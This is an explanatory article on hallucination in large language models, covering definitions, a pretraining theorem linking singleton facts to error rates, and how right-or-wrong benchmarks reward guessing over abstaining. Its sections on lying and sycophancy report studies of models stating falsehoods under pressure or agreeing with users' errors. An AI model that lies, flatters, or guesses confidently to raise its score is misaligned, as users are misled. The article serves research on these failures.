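# Hallucination in large language models, limited trust in them, and the tasks people still do better

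## What is a hallucination, and what would it mean to trust a model?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. They answer questions, write code and summarise documents, and their prose is fluent whether or not it is true. When a model presents a plausible falsehood as fact, the error is usually called a hallucination.

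Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On 11 November 2025 they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and none searched the web. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, said the letters can mean different things and gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange whose name does not fit the letters. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong (the Production Guild of Great Britain uses the abbreviation), and none said it didn't know or asked where the letters had come from. Newer models have since replaced these three, so the example illustrates the error but does not show how common it is now.

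### From predicted text to an assistant

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of general-purpose AI systems, describes how developers build a language model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, a network of interconnected nodes predicts the next piece of text in a vast collection, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections when a prediction is wrong. This takes billions or trillions of examples, and weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, in effect a very good autocomplete.

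Pretraining rewards a model for matching its training text, with no separate test for truth. Kalai and colleagues use the lead author's birthday as an example. If the date never occurs in the training text, a base model may still complete "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" with a date, because a date normally follows those words.

Post-training turns the autocomplete into an assistant. Developers train the model further on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reward can depend on which answers people prefer or, for tasks such as mathematics and programming, on whether the result is correct. These stages should remove many of the falsehoods that pretraining leaves behind, and to some extent they do.

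The product a person opens in a browser is a larger system containing one or more models, and its other parts affect which errors are possible. With retrieval, the system gives the model documents or search results to answer from. This helps a great deal when the answer is a fact somebody has written down, but the model can still misread the document or mix up its contents with what the model learned in training.

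Many current models also reason before answering by generating intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and explained that sugar looks dark once it is in coffee. A reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. The first system justified its wrong answer for every line of the riddle, so a tidy explanation is poor evidence that an answer is right.

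An agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a computer interface, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. A chatbot's false statement has no effect until somebody believes it, but an agent may act on its own false statement at the next step.

### False compared with what?

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as true. This excludes gibberish, which is not plausible, and abstention, the technical term for refusing to answer or saying "I don't know", which makes no false statement about the world. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's account of the work by Kalai and colleagues, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. Other definitions are wider, such as the one in *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), which includes logical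 contradictions and anything fabricated without a reliable basis.

Whether a reply is false also depends on the standard used to check it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general knowledge would mark it correct.

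Their remedy is to make the standard explicit. Anyone who tests for hallucination should specify a reference world $W$ (a document, a database, the real world), the part of $W$ that the model can see, and a policy $P$ for deciding which source wins when sources conflict. The tester then splits the model's output $y$ into its separate claims $C(y)$, and a truth function $T$ labels each claim true, false or unknown, given the input $x$. The output hallucinates if at least one claim comes out false:

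$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

If an article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations and a model's summary has the company exceeding them, the summary contradicts the article, which a reader can see without knowing anything about the company. If a model with no documents names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, the claim contradicts the facts, since Jon Fosse won. A statement is *grounded* if it conforms to the documents the model was given. A grounded statement can be false if the document is wrong, and a model can also happen to produce a true statement that its documents don't support.

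Work on summaries also distinguishes *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the source, from *extrinsic* ones, which add something that the source can neither confirm nor refute. An extrinsic hallucination may well be true, and the formula above would class it as "unknown" rather than as a hallucination. So a test that penalises every unsupported sentence will report more hallucinations than one that penalises only false sentences, even on the same output. Liu and colleagues note that a model can become more faithful to documents while becoming less accurate about the world.

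The same scheme applies to agents. Suppose an agent must press "Submit" on a payment page whose only buttons read "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". If it reports pressing a Submit button, it has hallucinated the button. If it describes the page correctly but presses Cancel, it has made a planning error, which is just as bad for the customer but needs a different fix.

Liu and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for errors in a model's internal picture of the world, and they exclude cases where a model is unsure but training has taught it to sound confident. But their formula depends only on the output, so a confident guess that turns out false still satisfies it. The exclusion would also remove much of what Kalai and colleagues are trying to explain, since they think hallucination persists mainly because tests reward guessing. It seems better to define the error by what the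 reader sees and treat its cause separately.

### Lies, flattery and miscalculation

If we define hallucination only by the text a model produces, we can't distinguish it from a lie without finding out what the model would have answered under other conditions. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement $S$ that differs from the speaker's belief $B$, with the intent that the listener accept $S$ as true. Because "belief" is a contentious word to apply to software, they give it a practical definition, the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions.

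Ren and colleagues' test has about 1,500 cases. In each, one prompt gives the model a reason to make a false statement, and others ask about the same fact without that pressure. They count a lie if the answer under pressure departs from the neutral answer, and an inaccuracy if the neutral answer is wrong. Across 27 models, all from early 2025 or before, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60). The scores are dated, but they show that models can become more knowledgeable without becoming more honest. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) also separates lies from inaccuracies, counting a false answer as a lie only when the model knows the truth.

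Flattery, or sycophancy in technical terms, is a further case. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes two forms. In sycophantic agreement, a user asserts that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees, although it gives the right answer when asked neutrally. In sycophantic praise, the model tells the user they are brilliant, regardless of the sum. Only the agreement produces a false statement about arithmetic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a response as sycophantic if it affirms the user's beliefs or self-image at the expense of independent judgement or correction, even if it contains no factual error.

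In practice, sycophancy is hard to separate from hallucination. Some tests follow a model's first answer with an objection and count any retreat as sycophancy. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) disputes this because a model may retreat out of uncertainty about its first answer rather than to flatter the user.

Ordinary miscalculation differs from all of these because the question already contains everything needed for the answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that counts three Ls in "SPELL". Models process text in chunks called tokens, which often span several letters, and this makes individual letters harder to count. Kalai and colleagues call this a hallucination too, and a wrong count stated flatly does fit the definition. Miscalculation is kept separate here because looking up more facts doesn't fix a counting error, while working through the word letter by letter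 may fix it.

### The dispute over the word

According to *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, the term "hallucination" entered generative modelling through programs that turned low-resolution pictures of faces into sharp ones. It had a roughly positive sense at first, because these programs were meant to add detail that the input lacked, to help with face recognition. Researchers in machine translation later used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence, and the present sense spread as models began to answer questions from memory.

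Many clinicians dislike the term "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, were early to argue for choosing the metaphor more carefully, and Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, argues that "hallucination" wrongly places the error in perception. A person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there, whereas the chatbots that failed on PGGB received the right four letters and made something up to fill in missing information. The medical term for this is confabulation, which *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* describes as producing false memories to fill gaps, without intending to deceive. A university blog post, *Confabulating instead of hallucinating in ChatGPT and generative AI errors* (2023), adds that the current usage stigmatises people who really do hallucinate.

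"Confabulation" is probably a better description than "hallucination", but researchers have already given it incompatible technical meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a 2024 article in *Nature*, applies it to answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as a random number inside the program. In its example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the word for nearly the opposite, a wrong answer that persists however one phrases the question. They would call the sotorasib error a "semantic illusion", their term for an error that some rewording or change of settings corrects.

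Researchers have counted different things as hallucinations. In the October 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, 21% counted departures from a supplied text, and 4% counted inconsistency within a response. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that hallucination and uncertainty should be distinguished, and 4 had done so in their own work.

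They then ran an experiment on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using quiz questions without documents. When a model got a question wrong, they asked it again in several paraphrases and under different instructions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations, and in 2% the model expressed uncertainty. Adding an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" cut confabulations to 4% and raised the uncertain share to 32%, so the models would withdraw many of their persistent errors when allowed to. The 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations did poorly at telling these categories apart, and flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident false ones.

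The labelling calls for caution for two reasons. It counts an error as a semantic illusion if the model answers correctly in even one of many attempts, so a lucky guess can pass for knowledge. It also counts an error as "uncertain" if the model expresses doubt under *any* of the tested conditions, even when its answer to the original question was wrong and expressed no doubt, and so would have misled someone who asked only that question. The audit of definitions does not depend on either choice, and it is reason enough to check what any published hallucination rate counts.

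### Trust, reliability and human advantage

A model's reliability is how often its output is right on a given kind of task. Trust is a person's willingness to act on that output without checking it. Someone who tells a pollster that chatbots are untrustworthy, but then pastes a chatbot's figures into a report without reading them, trusts the chatbot in this sense.

How much to trust a model's answer depends on its reliability, the harm an error would do, and the effort of checking. Suppose an answer is wrong with probability $p$, acting on a wrong answer wastes $L$ minutes, and a check that always finds the error takes $k$ minutes. Skipping the check saves time on average when $pL < k$. If $p$ is 2% and the check takes one minute, it makes sense to skip it when an error would waste ten minutes, but not when an error would waste a thousand. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented acronym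 with an invented capacity limit for a lift. Even if a model were equally reliable on both, the capacity limit would need more careful checking because an error could injure someone.

So users can trust a model too much or too little. Accepting its output when it is wrong is called overreliance, while checking everything a highly reliable model produces can take more time than the model saves. A user who knows only that 2% of answers are false on average has to check every answer or accept the risk on each, unless the model gives a usable indication of how uncertain each answer is.

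Whether people do better than a model is a separate question. People have an advantage at a task when their measured results are better than the model's on the same task, under stated conditions. Those conditions include who the people are, how long they have and what they may consult, since a specialist with a library and a passer-by with thirty seconds give very different human baselines. A model that errs on 10% of questions is unreliable for many purposes, but it still has the advantage if people err on 20% of the same questions. Even a model that is right 99% of the time does worse than people who are right 99.9% of the time.

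Some work stays with people for reasons unrelated to results. A law may require a doctor's signature on a prescription, and a grieving family may want a person to lead the funeral. Such rules and preferences can keep people in a job indefinitely, but they are not evidence that a person would do it more accurately than a model.

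## Why does learning from text produce false facts?

Models hallucinate partly because they learn from text containing falsehoods. But Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining pushes a model towards false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true and the text includes many people saying "I don't know".

The theorem applies to models that learn from a finite sample of text and match the distribution it came from fairly well. It can't cover every model, because some make no errors. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, and neither does one that recites a random document from its error-free training text. But these programs fail at the task of pretraining, which is to match the whole distribution, including the parts missing from the sample. A model that matched the distribution perfectly would also make no errors, but it would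 need an impossible amount of text.

### Writing is at least as hard as judging

The idea behind the proof is that a model that writes only valid text must, in effect, be able to tell valid text from invalid text. If it is hard to tell them apart, the model's text will contain errors.

Let $X$ be a finite set of plausible texts, excluding gibberish. Each text is either valid, and belongs to $V$, or an error, and belongs to $E$. For hallucination, $E$ contains the texts with at least one plausible falsehood. The sizes of the two sets are $|V|$ and $|E|$. The training text comes from a probability distribution $p$ with $p(E)=0$, so it contains no errors. The pretrained model generates each text $x$ with probability $\hat p(x)$, and its error rate is $\text{err}=\hat p(E)$.

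Now imagine a quiz. A fair coin decides whether the next text is a valid one drawn from $p$ or an error picked uniformly from $E$, and the player has to say which it is. We can make the model play by labelling a text "valid" if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$ and "error" otherwise. Write $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ for the share of quiz texts that this rule mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid?"). Then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|,$$

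where $T$ is the set of texts above the threshold $1/|E|$.

The proof starts from the errors that the rule classifies as valid. Each appears in the quiz with probability $1/(2|E|)$, but the model generates it with probability above $1/|E|$. So these errors add at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.

Below the threshold, the rule's mistakes are valid texts that it rejects. Let $B$ be the set of all texts at or below the threshold. Within $B$, $p$ gives probability only to valid texts, so these mistakes add $p(B)/2$ to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. The model itself gives $B$ a probability of at least $p(B)-\delta$. Very little of that goes to valid texts, because there are at most $|V|$ of them, each with probability at most $1/|E|$. The rest goes to errors. Adding the contributions from both sides of the threshold gives the inequality.

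The term $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one. On a true-or-false question the ratio is 1 and the inequality gives no useful bound, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate one for multiple choice. They also extend the main result to questions, where the ratio is the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

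### Why δ is small after pretraining

A model could satisfy the inequality without making errors if $\delta$ were large. $\delta$ is a crude measure of calibration. It is the difference between the probability the model gives to the texts it rates as likely and how often such texts really occur.

Suppose 70% of the training distribution lies above the threshold, but the model gives those texts only 60% of its probability, so that $\delta$ is 0.1. Multiplying all their probabilities by a factor $s$ slightly above 1, and shrinking everything else to keep the total at 1, would make the training text more probable. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss $L=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[-\log \hat p(x)]$, which is the model's average surprise at real text. Differentiating the loss of the rescaled model $\hat p_s$ gives

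$$\left.\frac{dL(\hat p_s)}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \hat p(T)-p(T),$$

and the size of this slope is exactly $\delta$. As long as $\delta$ is not zero, a simple adjustment would lower the loss, and training should find it if the network is flexible enough to make it.

A model can have a small $\delta$ without knowing much. One that gave every text the same probability would have $\delta=0$ and would be wrong almost all the time. $\delta$ can also grow in later training. The 2025 version of the paper from OpenAI reprints measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The theorem still holds for the later model, but it guarantees less when $\delta$ is larger.

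### Facts that appear only once

The bound matters most when correct answers can't be told from incorrect ones, as with arbitrary facts. Kalai and colleagues analyse a setting in which each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. Birthdays roughly fit this setting, since you can't work out one person's birthday from a million other people's.

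If the training text never gives a person's birthday, the model cannot distinguish the true date from the 364 false ones. Suppose the quiz rule labels a share $q$ of the possible dates "valid". It rejects the true date with probability $1-q$ and accepts a random false date with probability $q$. These two error rates average one half for any $q$, so the rule does no better than a coin toss on unseen facts. Therefore $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is at least roughly the share of questions that concern unseen facts.

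Nobody can count the facts that are missing from a sample, but an estimator devised by Alan Turing gets at their share indirectly. Take one of the $N$ training statements away at random. It would be new to somebody who had read all the others exactly when its fact appears only once. The share of training statements whose fact appears only once, the *singleton rate* $\text{sr}$, is therefore an estimate of the chance that the next statement will concern a fact not yet seen. Combining this with the main inequality, Kalai and colleagues show that with probability at least 99%

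$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta,$$

where $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$. The 2 counts the valid responses (the correct answer and "I don't know"), and the term with $N$ allows for bad luck in sampling.

In an example with invented counts, a corpus contains 100 million statements of birthdays and no abstentions. Of these, 20 million concern people who are mentioned once, and 80 million concern 4 million people with 20 mentions each. The singleton rate is 20% because it is a share of statements, although singletons make up 83% of the people. The corrections to subtract are $2/364 \approx 0.005$ and about 0.015 for sampling, so with $\delta=0$ the model will give a false birthday at least about 18% of the time when asked about people in the same proportions as the corpus. With one million statements and the same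 singleton rate, the sampling correction would be about 0.118 and the lower bound would fall to under 8%. The rule that 20% singletons means at least 20% hallucinations is a large-sample approximation.

The lower bound holds even if the model remembers the 20 million people it read about once. In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated algorithm that memorises every birthday in the corpus and picks a random date for everybody else. In the example it errs at most 20.1% of the time, always on people it never read about, so the bound is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve. If the corpus contains abstentions, the algorithm abstains on unseen questions as often as the source of the text would, but that rate doesn't reflect what the algorithm itself is missing.

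Most national capitals, by contrast, appear many times in the training text, so the singleton rate is about zero and the lower bound falls below zero. A negative lower bound doesn't guarantee a low error rate, but the memorising algorithm would make almost no errors on capitals, and real models rarely get them wrong. The same is true of Einstein's birthday, whereas a private person's birthday may appear only once, in an obituary.

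Invented references to books and articles are harder to explain by the singleton rate. A published title usually appears in several places, such as the author's web page, a CV and other people's bibliographies, so the singleton rate for titles should be low. Yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. The singleton rate is only a lower bound on a calibrated model's error rate, so errors above it need another explanation. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

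### Other causes

A model may be unsuited to the task, however much text it is trained on. Let $\text{opt}$ be the lowest misclassification rate that any of its quiz rules achieves, across all values of the model's adjustable settings and the threshold. Since $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ can't be lower than $\text{opt}$, the main inequality gives an error rate of at least $2\,\text{opt}$ minus the usual corrections. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predict each word from the previous two. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", a trigram model uses only "out of". Its prediction is the same whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, so if the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

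Letter counting is a more recent example. In May 2025, OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which the model receives as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. In ten trials, it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, wrote the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. These are old models, but the comparison suggests that DeepSeek-V3's errors came from how it handled the word.

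False statements in training text cause further errors. Base models can reproduce misconceptions and conspiracy theories from that text, and post-training removes some of these. The theorem assumes error-free text, so false text should lead to more errors than the bound implies.

Prompts that differ from the training text also cause errors. The OpenAI paper gives the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. This question may be rare in training text and may mislead some models, although they could in principle work out the answer.

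Finally, some questions have definite answers that no feasible computation will find, such as what an encrypted message says when you don't have the key. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) lists several problems whose difficulty grows very fast with their size. One is to write out every string of length $n$ in a two-letter alphabet, which takes at least $2^n$ steps. Another is to decide whether some subset of $n$ given integers adds up to a given number, which is infeasible for large $n$ if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. More training data doesn't remove these limits, though a model can still say it doesn't know.

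### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu and colleagues use Cantor's diagonal argument to argue that no language model can be free of hallucination. They list all the models in some class, at every stage of training, as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$, and all possible inputs as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$. They then define the correct answers $f$ so that, for every $i$, $f(s_i)$ differs from what $h_i$ outputs on $s_i$. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. If $f(s_i)$ instead differs from the outputs of all the models from $h_0$ to $h_i$ on $s_i$, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

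The mathematics is sound, but the "truth" in this argument is constructed specifically so that the models on the list get it wrong. It doesn't follow that they will fail on any question a person would want to ask. Xu and colleagues also say that their theorem doesn't apply when a model gets information about the truth from outside its training examples, such as from a database.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its importance, because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. A model that failed on every prompt longer than a billion characters would fail on infinitely many prompts, and hardly anybody would notice. They prove that with a suitable algorithm and enough good training data, the probability of hallucination can come arbitrarily close to zero. The result depends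 heavily on having enough data, which for birthdays would mean text that covers almost everybody users ask about. The singleton rate would then be near zero, so this result is compatible with the singleton bound.

Another argument that hallucination is inevitable concerns variety. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study a game in which an opponent secretly chooses a language, meaning any infinite set of strings, from a list of candidates. The opponent reveals the language's strings one at a time, and an algorithm must keep producing new strings that belong to the language, without ever learning whether it was right. Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that *identifying* the language in such a game is impossible in general. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that generating from it is possible for any countable list of candidates, with an algorithm that stops making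 mistakes after some finite point.

The algorithm gives up breadth to stay within the language. Early in the game it generates too broadly and produces strings outside the language, which is the analogue of hallucination. Later it restricts itself to an ever smaller part of the language. Engineers know a similar failure as mode collapse, in which a model produces only a narrow range of the outputs it should.

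According to *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether every algorithm must make this trade-off. Kalavasis and colleagues took up the question in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), and *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) credits that line of work with settling it for a large family of language models. OpenAI's researchers summarise the findings as showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or miss part of the valid range. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every hallucination rate there is a collection of languages that an algorithm can generate at that rate but no lower. It leaves for further work the question of how much breadth an algorithm can gain by allowing a given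 amount of error.

Could a model avoid hallucination by giving up calibration? Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this is not enough. They build on a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala, a forerunner of the singleton result, and define a model's innovation rate $g(U)$ as the probability that it produces a statement outside its training text. ($U$ is the set of such unseen statements, and $g$ is the model's distribution.) They assume that at most $K$ statements are true and that, given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Each unseen statement is then true with probability at most $K/|U|$. It follows that a model which innovates at all will hallucinate with probability at least $1-K/|U|$. They also bound the hallucination rate $g(H)$. For any $\eta$ between $K/|U|$ and 1, with probability at least $1-\eta$,

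$$g(H) \;\ge\; g(U)\left(1-\frac{K}{\eta\,|U|}\right).$$

In an invented example with a million true statements, a trillion unseen statements and $\eta = 0.01$, there is a 99% probability that at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false. Collecting more text doesn't help unless the model stops saying anything new.

That figure is far too high for a real model because it rests on the assumption of equal likelihood. A model that has learned arithmetic can correctly compare two numbers that it has never seen side by side. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions a model could make essentially no discoveries. They replace the assumption with a "frontier" of unseen statements, each of which has a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true.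 The ratio of expected discoveries to expected hallucinations on the frontier lies between $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ and $\beta/(1-\beta)$. If every frontier statement has an even chance of being true, the model makes one discovery per hallucination. A model that makes new statements will still get some wrong, but how many depends on how well the training text separates good conjectures from bad ones.

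The simplest reply to all these arguments is that a model can abstain. OpenAI's researchers describe a system made of a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which never hallucinates because it responds "I don't know" to anything else. By the main inequality it must have a large $\delta$, but a finished product doesn't need a small one. Xu and colleagues also concede that a model that never answers will never hallucinate.

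So it is fair to call hallucination inevitable for a calibrated base model faced with arbitrary facts it has never seen, but misleading to say the same of chatbots in general. A calculator with a database would not be a very useful assistant, because a useful assistant has to answer many questions that nobody wrote down in advance and decline those it would get wrong. None of these theorems rules out an assistant that does this very well on the questions people actually ask.

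### How well do experiments support the theory?

Developers of commercial models rarely release their training data, so outsiders can't compute a singleton rate for a leading chatbot and compare it with the chatbot's errors. The experiments use small models, or further training on small datasets, where researchers control how often each fact appears.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained these on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate (which they call the monofact rate) rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The theory predicts an increase, and the slope of one half doesn't contradict the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration,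 which also rose. But Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide and did not check it strictly, so their results support the relationship more than the exact formula.

They then fine-tuned four older language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies. Fewer singletons again meant fewer hallucinations. They also tested the theory's claim that miscalibration can reduce errors. Late in the training of the smallest T5 model, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, which made the model overconfident about those examples. Hallucinations fell by about 40%, and accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8–10%. Miscalibration evidently helps only if it pushes the model towards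 things it has learned well.

Kalai and colleagues cite this study as largely corroborating their theory. The study isn't a fully independent check, because the journal lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, whose initials and institutions match those of Kalai and Vempala.

Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked human and AI judges whether each generated text could be a review. The share of outputs judged not to be reviews closely tracked the share that were new. This is weak evidence about hallucination, because a text that couldn't be a review is more likely to be garbled than plausible but false. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

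Uzunoglu and colleagues ran the test on the most recent models. They trained gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B to propose the chemical formula of a material with given properties, and varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once (the singleton rate). On materials held out from the same database as the training data, gpt-oss-20b produced both more correct new formulas and more false ones as the singleton rate rose. The count of false formulas may be too high, because only the recorded formula was accepted as correct and another material might also have had the given properties. When they repeated the training data three or five times, calibration error grew with the singleton rate and the increase in correct new formulas disappeared, which is consistent with the role of calibration in the theory.

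## Why does later training not remove the guessing?

Santosh Vempala, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, said in a talk about it that post-training could in principle bring hallucination down to zero. A developer would have to train the model to abstain wherever it would otherwise get the answer wrong. Kalai and colleagues think this hasn't happened because developers judge models mainly by tests that give zero for both a wrong answer and an "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

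### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including abstention. If a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 0 = p \ge 0,$$

while abstaining scores 0. So answering never scores worse in expectation, and it scores better whenever $p>0$. Kalai and colleagues add that some answer always has $p>0$. If the list of possible answers is finite and at least one of them is correct, the probabilities of being correct must add up to at least 1, so they can't all be zero. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, which still beats a certain zero. Web search doesn't change this, because guessing still pays whenever the search fails to settle the question.

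Now suppose a wrong answer costs $L$ points. The expected score of an answer is $p-L(1-p)$, which is positive when

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

This $t$ is the *correctness threshold*, the probability of being right above which it pays to answer.

| Penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | Expected score of an answer that is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |
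| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 |

(OpenAI's 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75. This is a misprint, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

A tester can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a correct answer, $t$ for abstaining and 0 for an error. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives back 1, 0 and $-L$. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, answering gives a higher expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

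Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams use or have used them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. Candidates know the rule before they start, whereas most earlier work on hallucination applied penalties without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose *open rubrics*, which state in the question how the test will score errors and abstentions. When the penalty is hidden, a bold model beats a cautious one only if the penalty turns out to be low. When it is stated, a single model can guess if errors carry no penalty and abstain if the penalty is high.

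### What the popular tests reward

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models, and a leaderboard ranks models by their benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used by four prominent leaderboards in June 2025. Nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for declining to answer. The nine included the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and SWE-bench, where a faulty repair to a program scores the same as admitting failure.

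The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the survey covers only mid-2025. Some less prominent tests do allow abstention. One is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many about obscure people and events. According to *Measuring short-form factuality* (2024), which introduced the test, an ideal model would get as many questions right as possible and not attempt those where it lacks confidence. The test grades incorrect answers and unattempted questions separately, but developers often quote only the accuracy.

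Accuracy can be misleading here. Kalai and colleagues found this when they tested two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, first with the questions as written and then with an added instruction to always guess.

| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, questions as written | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, questions as written | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
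| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the questions as written, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. An earlier run published by OpenAI shows the same pattern with somewhat different figures. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate.

The table also suggests that GPT-5-mini abstained mostly on questions it would have gotten wrong. When told to guess, it answered about another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points. So it was right on roughly 9% of the questions it had been declining, compared with 43% of those it had answered without that instruction.

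### The experiment with four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues then asked whether scoring could discourage a developer from adopting a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026 they ran SimpleQA on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. The method was a consistency check in which the model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

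The results without any mention of scoring were as follows. Each wrong-answer share is the model's accuracy minus its score with a penalty of 1.

| Model | Correct, without check → with check | Wrong, without check → with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
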